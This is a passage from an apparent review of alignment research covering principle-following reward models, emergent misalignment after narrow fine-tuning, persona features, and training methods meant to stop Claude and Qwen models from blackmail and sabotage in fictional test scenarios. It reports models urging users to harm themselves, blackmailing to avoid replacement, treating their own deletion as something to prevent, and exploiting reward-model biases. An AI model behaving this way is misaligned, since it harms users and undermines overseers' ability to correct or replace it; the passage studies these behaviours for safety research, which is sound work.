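A written principle can also counteract reward models' known tendency to favour detailed, well-formatted answers. RM-Bench, another test of reward models, includes hard pairs in which the correct answer is short and the wrong one is detailed and well formatted. With a principle that put accuracy ahead of length and presentation, RewardAnything chose correctly in 84.4% of these pairs, compared with 74.4% for Qwen3-8B and 52.6% for a conventional Skywork model. Yu and colleagues reported an overall score of 86.4% for RewardAnything, but Wang and colleagues note that the formula used to calculate it was inaccurate. The average over the benchmark's four subjects is 83.1%.

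Wang and colleagues took their principles from written comments by more than 7,000 human annotators. They had a language model extract each principle that a comment mentioned, along with whether the answer met it. They kept only the principles that an answer's annotators shared, which left 1,414 distinct ones. Their reward model learns to predict whether an answer satisfies a given principle, and it can outperform a conventional one trained on the same prompts and answers. They also built a benchmark of 487 human-labelled pairs to test principles such as avoiding repetition. Because the training principles include very similar ones, the benchmark tests whether a model can apply a principle more than whether it can handle a new one.

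Several projects in 2026 changed where the criteria come from or how a model uses them. *AdaPRA* (2026) describes a judge for long data-analysis tasks that receives its criteria as input, like RewardAnything, but can revise them during the task. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) uses fixed criteria instead. Its builders derived 25 written criteria from preference data, had two large models score answers against them, and trained five linear layers on frozen representations to predict those scores. The resulting score is explicit and people can read what it means, but a user can't replace the criteria without training new layers.

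Letting a judge write its own criteria is riskier. *C2* (2026) reports that self-written criteria made a reasoning judge less accurate. *C2* addressed this by training the judge on both helpful and misleading criteria. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 78.5%, as good as an ordinary judge using criteria from a model four times as large.

### Following a principle without having learned it

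A reward model that applies an unseen principle has shown a general skill at judging answers by a written standard. It hasn't necessarily learned to apply that principle when nobody states it. RewardAnything could prefer concise answers when the principle calls for them and go back to preferring long ones without it. Much of the skill was present before training, since Qwen3-8B already scored 71.3%. The same distinction applies to assistants trained to reason over new principles, which must act on the principles as well as score by them.

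Even skill at following principles is hard to measure, because a model can reach the right verdict without using the principle. The conventional FsfairX model scored 71.4% on RABench with no training in following principles, so many of the pairs probably have an answer that is better by most standards. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, found more direct evidence of the problem. They trained a model to write criteria from the instruction alone, and a separate judge applied them. Reinforcement learning on the criteria-writing model made the verdicts more accurate but the criteria less faithful. More accurate verdicts also didn't always produce a better language model when the scores were used to train one.

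A reward model can also rely on a shortcut when it interprets a principle. If it treats "thorough" as meaning "long", a principle that asks for thorough answers will bring back the preference for length. A developer who notices this can add a sentence to the principle, which is much easier than collecting new judgements.

A stricter test would use the same answers with opposing principles, much as RMGAP uses the same answers with different prompts. A model that ignored the principles would score exactly 50%. RABench can't be used this way because the language models wrote new answers for each principle. The test would also need principles that conflict with the model's usual preferences, because the reward models in GENIES followed ordinary instructions fairly well but failed when a prompt offered money for disobeying. Passing would show that the written principle determines the model's verdict.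 Researchers would have to test the model again without the principle to find out what it had learned from its training signals.

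## How far the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread

Puri and Prakash's reward model preferred harmful medical advice, and this preference extended to harmful advice about law and home repairs. The effects can spread further in models that write answers. After fine-tuning on a few thousand examples about one subject, some of these models produce kinds of harm that the examples didn't contain. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

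### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident and reported it in 2025. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with an ordinary Python task and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, such as one that lets an attacker run commands on a database. The user does not ask for the flaw, and the assistant does not mention it.

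The team then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. In one they asked how to make a quick buck, and in another they offered to grant the model a single wish. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the model's answers to unrelated prompts, in which it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get cash, and called for the eradication of humanity.

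Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and 4.7% for an open Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters.

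Two control datasets help to locate the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, so training on code, even insecure code, is not enough on its own to cause the effect. Betley's team suggested that a security hole implies malice only when the user didn't ask for it.

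*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later found an exception. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching examples gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions came with a similar note about preparing materials for a class, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

The insecure code examples fit both a narrow rule, "put security holes in code", and a broad one, "do harm". The preference pairs in which every better answer was both long and correct also fit two rules.

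The exact rates of misbehaviour are less reliable than the effect itself, because they depend on the questions, the judge and the format of the answers. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate on Betley's eight questions could misbehave in very different ways.

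### A character learned from text

The first explanation is that the model takes on a general character, or persona. In pretraining it learned to continue text by many kinds of character, including villains. An assistant that plants security holes is more likely to be malicious than well-meaning, so training on such answers strengthens the malicious character, along with its other habits. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes a general version of this idea, the persona selection model, but notes that this theory does not predict how coherent the new character will be.

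In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment even when the training data isn't code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme as ways to make money quickly. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause this misalignment.

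The team then applied a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to GPT-4o. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. To find out which ones affected behaviour, they added each to the model's internal state as it answered, a technique called steering.

Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which the team named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a chatbot to act as if it had no restrictions. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change was also easy to reverse, as 35 further training steps on secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1%.

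Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and retrieved recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating some of those can make the model behave well again.

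Steering experiments show that these features can cause misbehaviour, not just correlate with it. But the evidence does not point to a single evil character, because several of the ten features concern sarcasm and different datasets strengthened different features. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful recommendations.

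*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning weakens the model's safety training. Two results suggest that this is not the main cause. Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Drake and Eberstadt found that training on secure code moved a model's internal states about as far back towards its pretrained state as training on insecure code did, but didn't cause the misalignment.

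### Shared directions and the easier solution

If different datasets strengthen the same character, they should change a model's internal states in similar ways. Anna Soligo and colleagues tested this in 2025. For each model, they subtracted the average internal state for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones to get a "misalignment direction", a method Fein and colleagues later applied to length. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a later paper from the group argues that models learn the broad solution because the training procedure finds it more easily than the narrow one.

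Fine-tuning a model to give bad medical advice could plausibly make it give bad advice on other subjects too. To give bad advice only about medicine, the model must also recognise which questions are medical. Giving bad advice about everything doesn't require this, and training only on medical examples never penalises it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied the learning rate in different patterns, looking for a way to teach the advice with less effect on the model's other behaviour. They found no resulting model that learned the examples equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere.

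However, the broad solution is not always the easier one. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned if they trained only a small set of added weights, compared with 0.3% if they trained all the weights. They suggest that a small set of weights has to use an existing tendency towards harm, while the full network has room for a separate solution that only affects code. But training on bad medical advice caused widespread misalignment with both methods, at rates of about 25% and 22%.

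The directions were also less similar to each other. The raw similarity between the financial and sports directions was 0.57, but it fell to 0.04 after correcting for the tendency of a model's internal states to point in similar directions whatever the text. The largest corrected similarity between any two datasets' directions was 0.27, for code and medicine. By contrast, directions from repeated training runs on the same code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. The datasets therefore seem to strengthen partly related tendencies rather than one common trait.

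### Measuring distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation. They argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data and weakens as prompts become less like that data.

They measure how similar each test prompt is to the training data, using the model as it was before the harmful fine-tuning. They run this model on every training prompt and record its internal state at a middle layer, at the prompt's last token. The average of these states, c, is the centre of the training data. They then record the state for each test prompt and define the prompt's distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity between that state and c. Unlike the duplicate search by Spiesberger and colleagues, this method compares the model's internal states. In an invented example with two numbers per state,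 let c be (1, 0). A prompt at (0.8, 0.6) has a distance of 0.2 and one at (0.6, 0.8) has a distance of 0.4, so the fine-tuned model should give fewer harmful answers to the second.

Betley's eight questions are too few to test this, so the team sampled 2,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Many of these prompts give no opportunity for a harmful answer. To remove those, the team told a small Qwen model to be evil, had it answer every prompt, and kept the 822 whose answers scored above 50 out of 100 for evilness. GPT-5.4 scored the answers, both here and in the main experiment.

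The team fine-tuned six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations. For each combination they sorted the prompts by distance from the training data, divided them into groups of up to 20 and averaged the evilness scores in each group. Distance and evilness had an average rank correlation of −0.73, so harmful answers were more common closer to the training data. Before fine-tuning the correlation was −0.07.

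Averaging makes the trend look tighter than it is for individual prompts. If the relation is linear and the remaining variation is random, a correlation of only about −0.23 across individual prompts would become −0.73 across averages of 20 prompts. The team also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, although many other layers showed the same trend. Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support. They found that Qwen models' internal states before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in how harmful the models' answers to each question were afterwards.

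The distance trend may partly reflect how open-ended the prompts were. For the three advice datasets, which supplied eight of the 12 combinations, prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. For insecure code, Li and colleagues found no strong relation between distance and open-endedness, yet the distance trend still appeared.

The evilness scores are also imprecise. On 200 answers, GPT-5.4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human scores, and its average correlation with two other leading models was also 0.60. Li and colleagues consider the scores reliable enough, but this agreement is only moderate. Random errors would tend to hide a trend rather than create one. GPT-5.4 could create a trend by consistently scoring answers to some kinds of prompt more harshly, but its scores showed almost no trend in the models before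 fine-tuning.

### Tests of the persona explanation

Li and colleagues ran three experiments to test the persona explanation directly. In the first, they changed the format of the training data but kept its content. For example, they turned a wrong answer about blood donation into a computer function that applies the same wrong rule, and rewrote insecure code as advice about programming. Changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. Examples written as advice, which look more like the test questions, had more effect than examples written as code.

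This is hard to explain by the content of the examples alone. Their format may also affect what they imply about the assistant's character. Telling a patient something false looks like malice, while the same error in a function could be an ordinary bug.

In the second experiment, the team compared misalignment directions from datasets with different formats. One dataset contained harmless statements of odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on such statements can also cause emergent misalignment.

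| Model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 |

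In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction from insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. These results count strongly against a single universal misalignment direction. They do not refute a persona explanation with several characters, which the sarcasm features had already suggested.

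The third experiment compared fine-tuning with prompting. The team told models to be evil, or showed them eight examples of evil answers, and looked for the same distance trend. This time they used all 2,000 prompts, because an evil instruction had helped select the subset of 822. The table gives the correlations between evilness and distance from the insecure-code data.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
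|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that prompted personas show no distance trend, but for the evil instruction this is true only on average. The instruction produced as strong a trend in Olmo as fine-tuning did, and an equally strong trend in the opposite direction in Gemma. The comparison with fine-tuning is also uneven, because an instruction to be evil applies to every prompt, whereas a model that learns a character from coding examples could also learn to associate that character with code.

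Other evidence suggests that prompting and fine-tuning have more in common. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used both methods to strengthen 24 traits, such as spitefulness and cooperation, and measured the side effects on the other traits. The side effects of an instruction correlated with those of fine-tuning at 0.58. When the prompt gave example answers instead, the correlation was only 0.16 for a Qwen chat model, compared with 0.67 for its pretrained version. No method fully predicted the side effects.

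### What a distance trend can establish

Similarity-based generalisation predicts that the effects of fine-tuning weaken as prompts become less like the training data. A learned trait that familiar-looking prompts bring out more strongly would produce the same trend. In Betley's original experiment, GPT-4o's misalignment rate rose from 20% to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks, which both accounts can explain.

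Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. Because of the safe recipes, a model that always did harm would not fit the training data. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% when an instruction asked for answers in the form of a Python string.

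In these cases, resemblance to the training data determined when the models misbehaved, but it does not explain what they did. The training examples were code with security holes, yet when given the Python instruction, the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived people on subjects unrelated to code. If they had only been copying the nearest training examples, they should have produced more insecure code. The models had evidently learned something more general, which Dubiński and colleagues describe as a "conditional persona".

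The original controls support this reading. The secure-code dataset used the same prompts as the insecure one, so for a given starting model, every test question is equally far from both. Yet only the insecure dataset made the model misaligned. Distance can therefore predict which prompts a misaligned model will answer harmfully, but not whether training will make the model misaligned.

Distance does not always predict the effects of narrow fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to Betley's questions, evilness scores could change by more than 50 points, and distance was almost useless for predicting the changes (correlations of −0.06 to −0.12). A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's evilness scores on other prompts predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. This is good evidence that the changes are not random, but such a direction is not a simple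 measure of similarity.

Models seem able to misbehave broadly without adopting an evil character. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own setting. Fine-tuning still raised the rate of misaligned answers about gender equality from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%, because the models applied the trained behaviour in settings where it was wrong. This fits Li and colleagues' view that misalignment is ordinary generalisation.

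Supporters of the persona explanation do not appear to have replied directly to Li and colleagues. The closest thing to a reply is the idea of conditional personas, which Dubiński and colleagues proposed a few months before Li and colleagues' paper. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on both the Dubiński study and the original one, Evans still guesses that most sophisticated behaviour in language models works through personas.

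Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since suggested, in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, that a model has a default persona, which affects its behaviour everywhere, and local personas that particular instructions bring out. Their explanation predicts that the effects of training should spread widely when it changes the default persona but not when it changes a local one.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two small models on four habits, including mentioning goblins, under 15 different instructions. The further an instruction moved a model's internal state from its default before fine-tuning, the more the habit stayed tied to that instruction afterwards (a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other). They then trained a model to respond under a "playful" instruction as it would by default. As they had predicted, habits it later learned under that instruction spread more widely.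 This intervention is better evidence than the correlation alone that distance affects how far habits spread. However, the habits were mostly milder than emergent misalignment, and the experiments measured distance between instructions rather than between subject areas.

Distance also matters more for some traits than for others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then tested them on others. If p is the rate of the behaviour on the training subject and q the rate on another, the results lay close to

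Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For example, if we make up values of −0.5 for α and 0.5 for β, a rate of 50% on the training subject corresponds to 31% on the other subject, and 84% corresponds to 50%.

Each pair of subjects had its own line, which was roughly the same for all five models. Unsafe advice usually weakened on other subjects, but sycophancy was about as common there as on the training subject. The other subjects were all kinds of advice, so this does not show that sycophancy would spread equally far beyond advice. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so they learned less of the unsafe behaviour on every subject. Training only the last three layers made the line for unsafe advice flatter, so a model could learn the behaviour well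 on one subject and show less of it on the others.

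## Training on reasons compared with training on examples

Training a model on harmful advice about one subject can make it behave badly on others, and developers would like training in good conduct to generalise as widely. One approach is to teach the model the reasons for its conduct as well as examples of it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early version, in which the company taught its o-series models the text of its safety specifications and trained them to reason about it before answering. Kutasov and colleagues later compared reasons with examples more directly, while trying to stop Claude models from blackmailing engineers.

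### Near-copies of the test

The three fictional scenarios used to measure misconduct each gave Claude Sonnet 4 a goal and an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model took the opportunity 22% of the time on average. Its pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so it could not have read about them.

The team generated tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests, had Claude respond to them, and used a language model to remove the responses in which Claude misbehaved. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining examples reduced misconduct only to 15%. Selecting responses with Anthropic's own reward model was even less effective. The team thinks this reward model was poor at scoring conduct in such situations.

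Next, the team collected responses after giving Claude extra instructions to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training, so Sonnet 4 saw only the scenario and the response. With the best set of instructions, misconduct fell to about 3%.

Two of the training responses illustrate the difference. In one from the original set, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats decides not to sabotage a rival system, after writing mostly about the rival's safety record and its own goals. In one from the new set, an AI facing an unfair performance comparison considers falsifying the data, but sets out its duty to be honest and decides to object openly through the proper channels. Both AIs behave well, but the second explains its reasons much more fully.

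### Advice about someone else's dilemma

A model trained on near-copies of a test might only learn to pass the test. The team therefore built a second dataset, called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests keeping human approval for the most disruptive measures. Nobody in the conversation threatens to shut the AI down, and the AI has no tools to misuse.

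| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Training tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies with more ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data achieved the same result as a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a wider range of situations. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near-copies of the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-copies.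 The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The advice data worked better than the near-copies, which suggests that Sonnet 4 did not generalise mainly by surface resemblance to its training cases. However, the team prepared the responses in the two datasets differently. For the advice data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the response to match the constitution more closely. When the team skipped this step, misconduct was 19%, little better than with no additional training. Skipping a similar step that improved the users' questions raised misconduct only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. The team's detailed account describes no constitutional rewriting for the near-copies, so part of the advantage of the advice data may come from better responses.

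### What changed along with the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions, but none of these comparisons changes only the reasons. In a shorter account of the work, they say they rewrote the near-copy responses to include deliberation about values, but in the longer account they explain that they generated new responses under added instructions. An instruction to be transparent can change what an AI does as well as how it explains itself, for example by leading it to report a problem it would otherwise have ignored. The rewriting step for the advice data has the same problem, because a response that fits the constitution better may give different advice. The original near-copy responses also contained some ethical reasoning, so that experiment compared less reasoning with more.

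It's also unclear how the reasons worked. The team had turned off the model's private reasoning for these datasets, so the reasons were part of the text shown to the user. After training on the advice data, the model wrote a long analysis in the blackmail scenario. It listed five options, rejected blackmail as coercive, and accepted its replacement as a legitimate decision by the company. Training may have changed which considerations influence the model's decisions. Or it may have taught the model to write an ethical analysis first, and the model then acted consistently with that analysis. If so, the improvement might disappear when the model has to act without writing anything first.

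De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied this question with a much simpler behaviour. They wanted a small Qwen model to put its final answer in a box, whatever the subject, but trained it only on 150 maths problems with boxed answers. In some versions of the data, every answer began with the same added sentence. They then asked the model for things like gift ideas and technical help, and counted the boxed answers.

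| Sentence added to every training answer | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| The model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same sentence, with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |
| The model puts full effort into every question | 44.5% |

With examples alone, the model boxed its answers mostly in maths. Adding a sentence that stated the general policy made boxing carry over to nearly everything, even when the training penalty ignored the boxed answers. The model probably learned to write the sentence and then do what it described. Inserting the sentence at the start of an answer also made boxing more likely. In a similar model trained with the sentence in varying positions, boxing still carried over.

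The sentence in the fourth row of the table never mentions boxes, yet it produced more than half of the improvement. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why, but they suggest that it may encourage the model to treat every prompt as a problem with a formatted answer. Other irrelevant sentences had a smaller effect, with rates as low as 21.5%. Part of the benefit of adding reasons to training data, including in the Claude experiments, may therefore have nothing to do with the content of those reasons. Also, the sentence about boxing is a policy rather than a reason, since it doesn't explain why anyone would want the box.

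A second experiment used real reasons. GPT-4.1 wrote advice on everyday questions involving animals, then rewrote it to make the concern for animal welfare more explicit. For a control, it kept the recommendations but replaced the moral reasons with practical ones. For example, both versions recommend moving a harmless spider instead of killing it, but the first says the spider may be able to suffer, and the control says moving it makes less mess. On 200 new prompts, models trained on the moral reasons expressed more concern for animals than models trained on the practical ones. But the judge scored expressed concern, which the control data left out, so the result doesn't show that the two kinds of model would recommend different actions.

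### Documents and the pretraining prior

Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude's original misconduct to its pretraining prior, which shaped its behaviour in situations where the chat-based safety training had no examples. They think the model learned what to expect of AIs largely from science fiction, in which many AIs behave badly.

In one scenario, changing the AI's name from Claude raised the rate of misconduct. This suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour partly to the name and left other AI characters closer to the prior. But misconduct was still quite common under the name Claude. The test shows that the bad behaviour depended on the character the model was playing, but not where that behaviour came from.

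Another possibility was that later training had accidentally rewarded misconduct, which should have made it more common. When Kutasov and colleagues ran a reduced version of that training on a smaller model, misconduct fell slightly, then levelled off. However, the reduced version focused on alignment data, so it is weaker evidence about training for skills such as coding.

The team tested this more directly by changing the prior to see whether behaviour changed. They used synthetic document training, which uses generated texts describing facts or values rather than example conversations. They took a model that had only been pretrained, trained it on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave as Claude's constitution recommends, and then fine-tuned it on ordinary chat. It showed significantly less misconduct than a model not trained on the stories, even though the stories were not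 written to resemble the test scenarios.

A much larger collection added imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution. Training on this collection, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 22%, which was an average over three scenarios for a finished assistant. The advantage also persisted when the team used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model for harmlessness.

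A model could learn to recite a constitution without following it. Across the team's experimental models, those that remembered the constitution better also answered open questions about values better and blackmailed less often. The team takes this as evidence that the models had partly internalised the content. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text might have improved all three results separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

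Studies by other groups give the pretraining explanation mixed support. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the training text described well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. More documents about well-behaved AIs cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The effect was weaker after post-training but did not disappear.

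OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a largely unsuccessful attempt to extend this result to a model similar to o4-mini. One version trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on the same number of documents about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither. All three then trained on reasoning, mainly in maths and coding.

On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the versions ranked as expected. On most chat tests, the two document-trained versions behaved about equally well, and no worse than the version without documents. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, the three had similar average scores. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about alignment failures may make the topic more prominent to a model, whether the stories end well or badly. On the blackmail test, however, the version trained on documents about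 good AIs did better than the one trained on documents about bad AIs.

These results weaken the claim that stories about AIs shape models' behaviour in every setting, but they don't directly contradict Anthropic's results. OpenAI used different documents and left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. Documents may help mainly by changing what a model learns from later examples.

### One set of examples, two values

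*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a more controlled experiment than those on Claude. A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants a model to behave. The method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains the model on synthetic documents about its spec, before it is trained on examples of the behaviour.

To demonstrate the method, they fine-tuned a model on conversations in which the assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordability or because they favour American things. A model could also learn the preferences as facts about cheese that imply nothing else. As with the preference pairs in which every better answer was both long and correct, more examples of the same kind would not determine which interpretation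 the model learns.

The team wrote two specs, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by a preference for American culture. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one on documents about each spec, and then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. The model trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper and more accessible options in subjects such as art, transport and fashion. The model trained on the American culture spec endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the fine-tuning examples were identical, the documents must have caused the difference.

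The examples also contributed, since models that had read the documents but had not trained on the cheese conversations showed the same values less strongly. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and including both in the same texts was not enough.

This is strong evidence that a stated principle can determine how a model extends a set of examples. The documents supplied the principle, so the result does not show that the model would have found it without help.

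Li and colleagues then tried the method on a problem closer to Anthropic's. Two Qwen models acted as a company's email agent, discovered that they might be replaced, and could leak data or endanger an employee. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations of one question and one answer.

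| Training | Qwen2.5-32B misconduct | Qwen3-32B misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations that include written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The method in the middle row follows the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, so even training on examples with explicit reasoning did less than adding the documents. But when the team increased the fine-tuning set towards 80,000 examples, Qwen3 models trained on conversations with reasoning caught up, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero. The team ran that comparison only once for each setting, and the test had become too easy to show whether the documents still helped.

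Another experiment compared explanations with more detailed rules, using three specs that shared five core rules. One contained only those rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added more specific rules of the same length as the explanations. Both longer specs reduced misconduct, but the explanations better prevented models from twisting the rules to justify harm. The Decoder gives the example of a model that treated its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. Such reasoning occurred in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5 with only the core rules, 12% with more rules and 2% with explanations. A very general principle, such as behaving like an ethical human, worked less well than concrete guidance.

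De la Fuente and Conmy tested how well the resulting behaviour lasts, using Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues had released. They continued training the models on the original model's answers to ordinary instructions unrelated to the spec. At the worst point, the model trained only on conversations had lost 88% of its improvement in conduct, while the one trained on the documents before the conversations had lost 39%. Each result comes from a single run.

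They also found that the training reduced accuracy on a set of difficult science questions, an effect Li and colleagues had not measured. The original Qwen3 scored about 70%, compared with 46.0% after fine-tuning on the conversations and 56.6% when it was trained on the documents first. The training answers came from Claude, and imitating another model's reasoning seems to have disrupted Qwen's own. In a version without the documents, mixing in Qwen's answers to unrelated questions from the start restored most of the lost accuracy and kept misconduct low.

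### Biases left out of training

Documents can also teach a model to extend a bad principle. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, then challenged other teams to discover its hidden aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

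The researchers first trained a model on generated documents describing 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then chose 46 of these biases for the model to practise exploiting and held out another 5. They collected preference pairs in which the preferred answer exploited more biases, and removed examples involving the held-out five. After direct preference optimisation on the remaining pairs, the model exploited both the trained and the held-out biases more often than it had after training on the documents alone.

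Two of the biases, adding chocolate to a recipe and ending an answer by recommending films, have little in common, so overall similarity between answers can't easily explain the result. A better explanation is that the model learned a general policy of doing what reward models score highly, and applied it to the other biases on the list. Kutasov and colleagues cite the original experiment as a reason to expect that training a model on part of a described character can bring out the whole character.

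The preference training excluded the five held-out biases, but the model had been trained on text describing them. In a stricter test, a news article in the prompt described an entirely new bias. Llama exploited this bias only slightly more often when the article attributed it to a reward model than when the article attributed it to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. The policy therefore barely extended to biases that were absent from all of the model's training.

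The type of training signal also mattered. When Sheshadri and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the best answers instead of preference pairs, the model exploited the trained biases more but the held-out ones less than before. They suspect their filter missed some answers in which a held-out bias could have applied but didn't. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers would teach the model to leave out the bias too. In a preference pair, both answers usually lack the held-out bias, so comparing them doesn't discourage it.

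### Principles that arrive in the prompt

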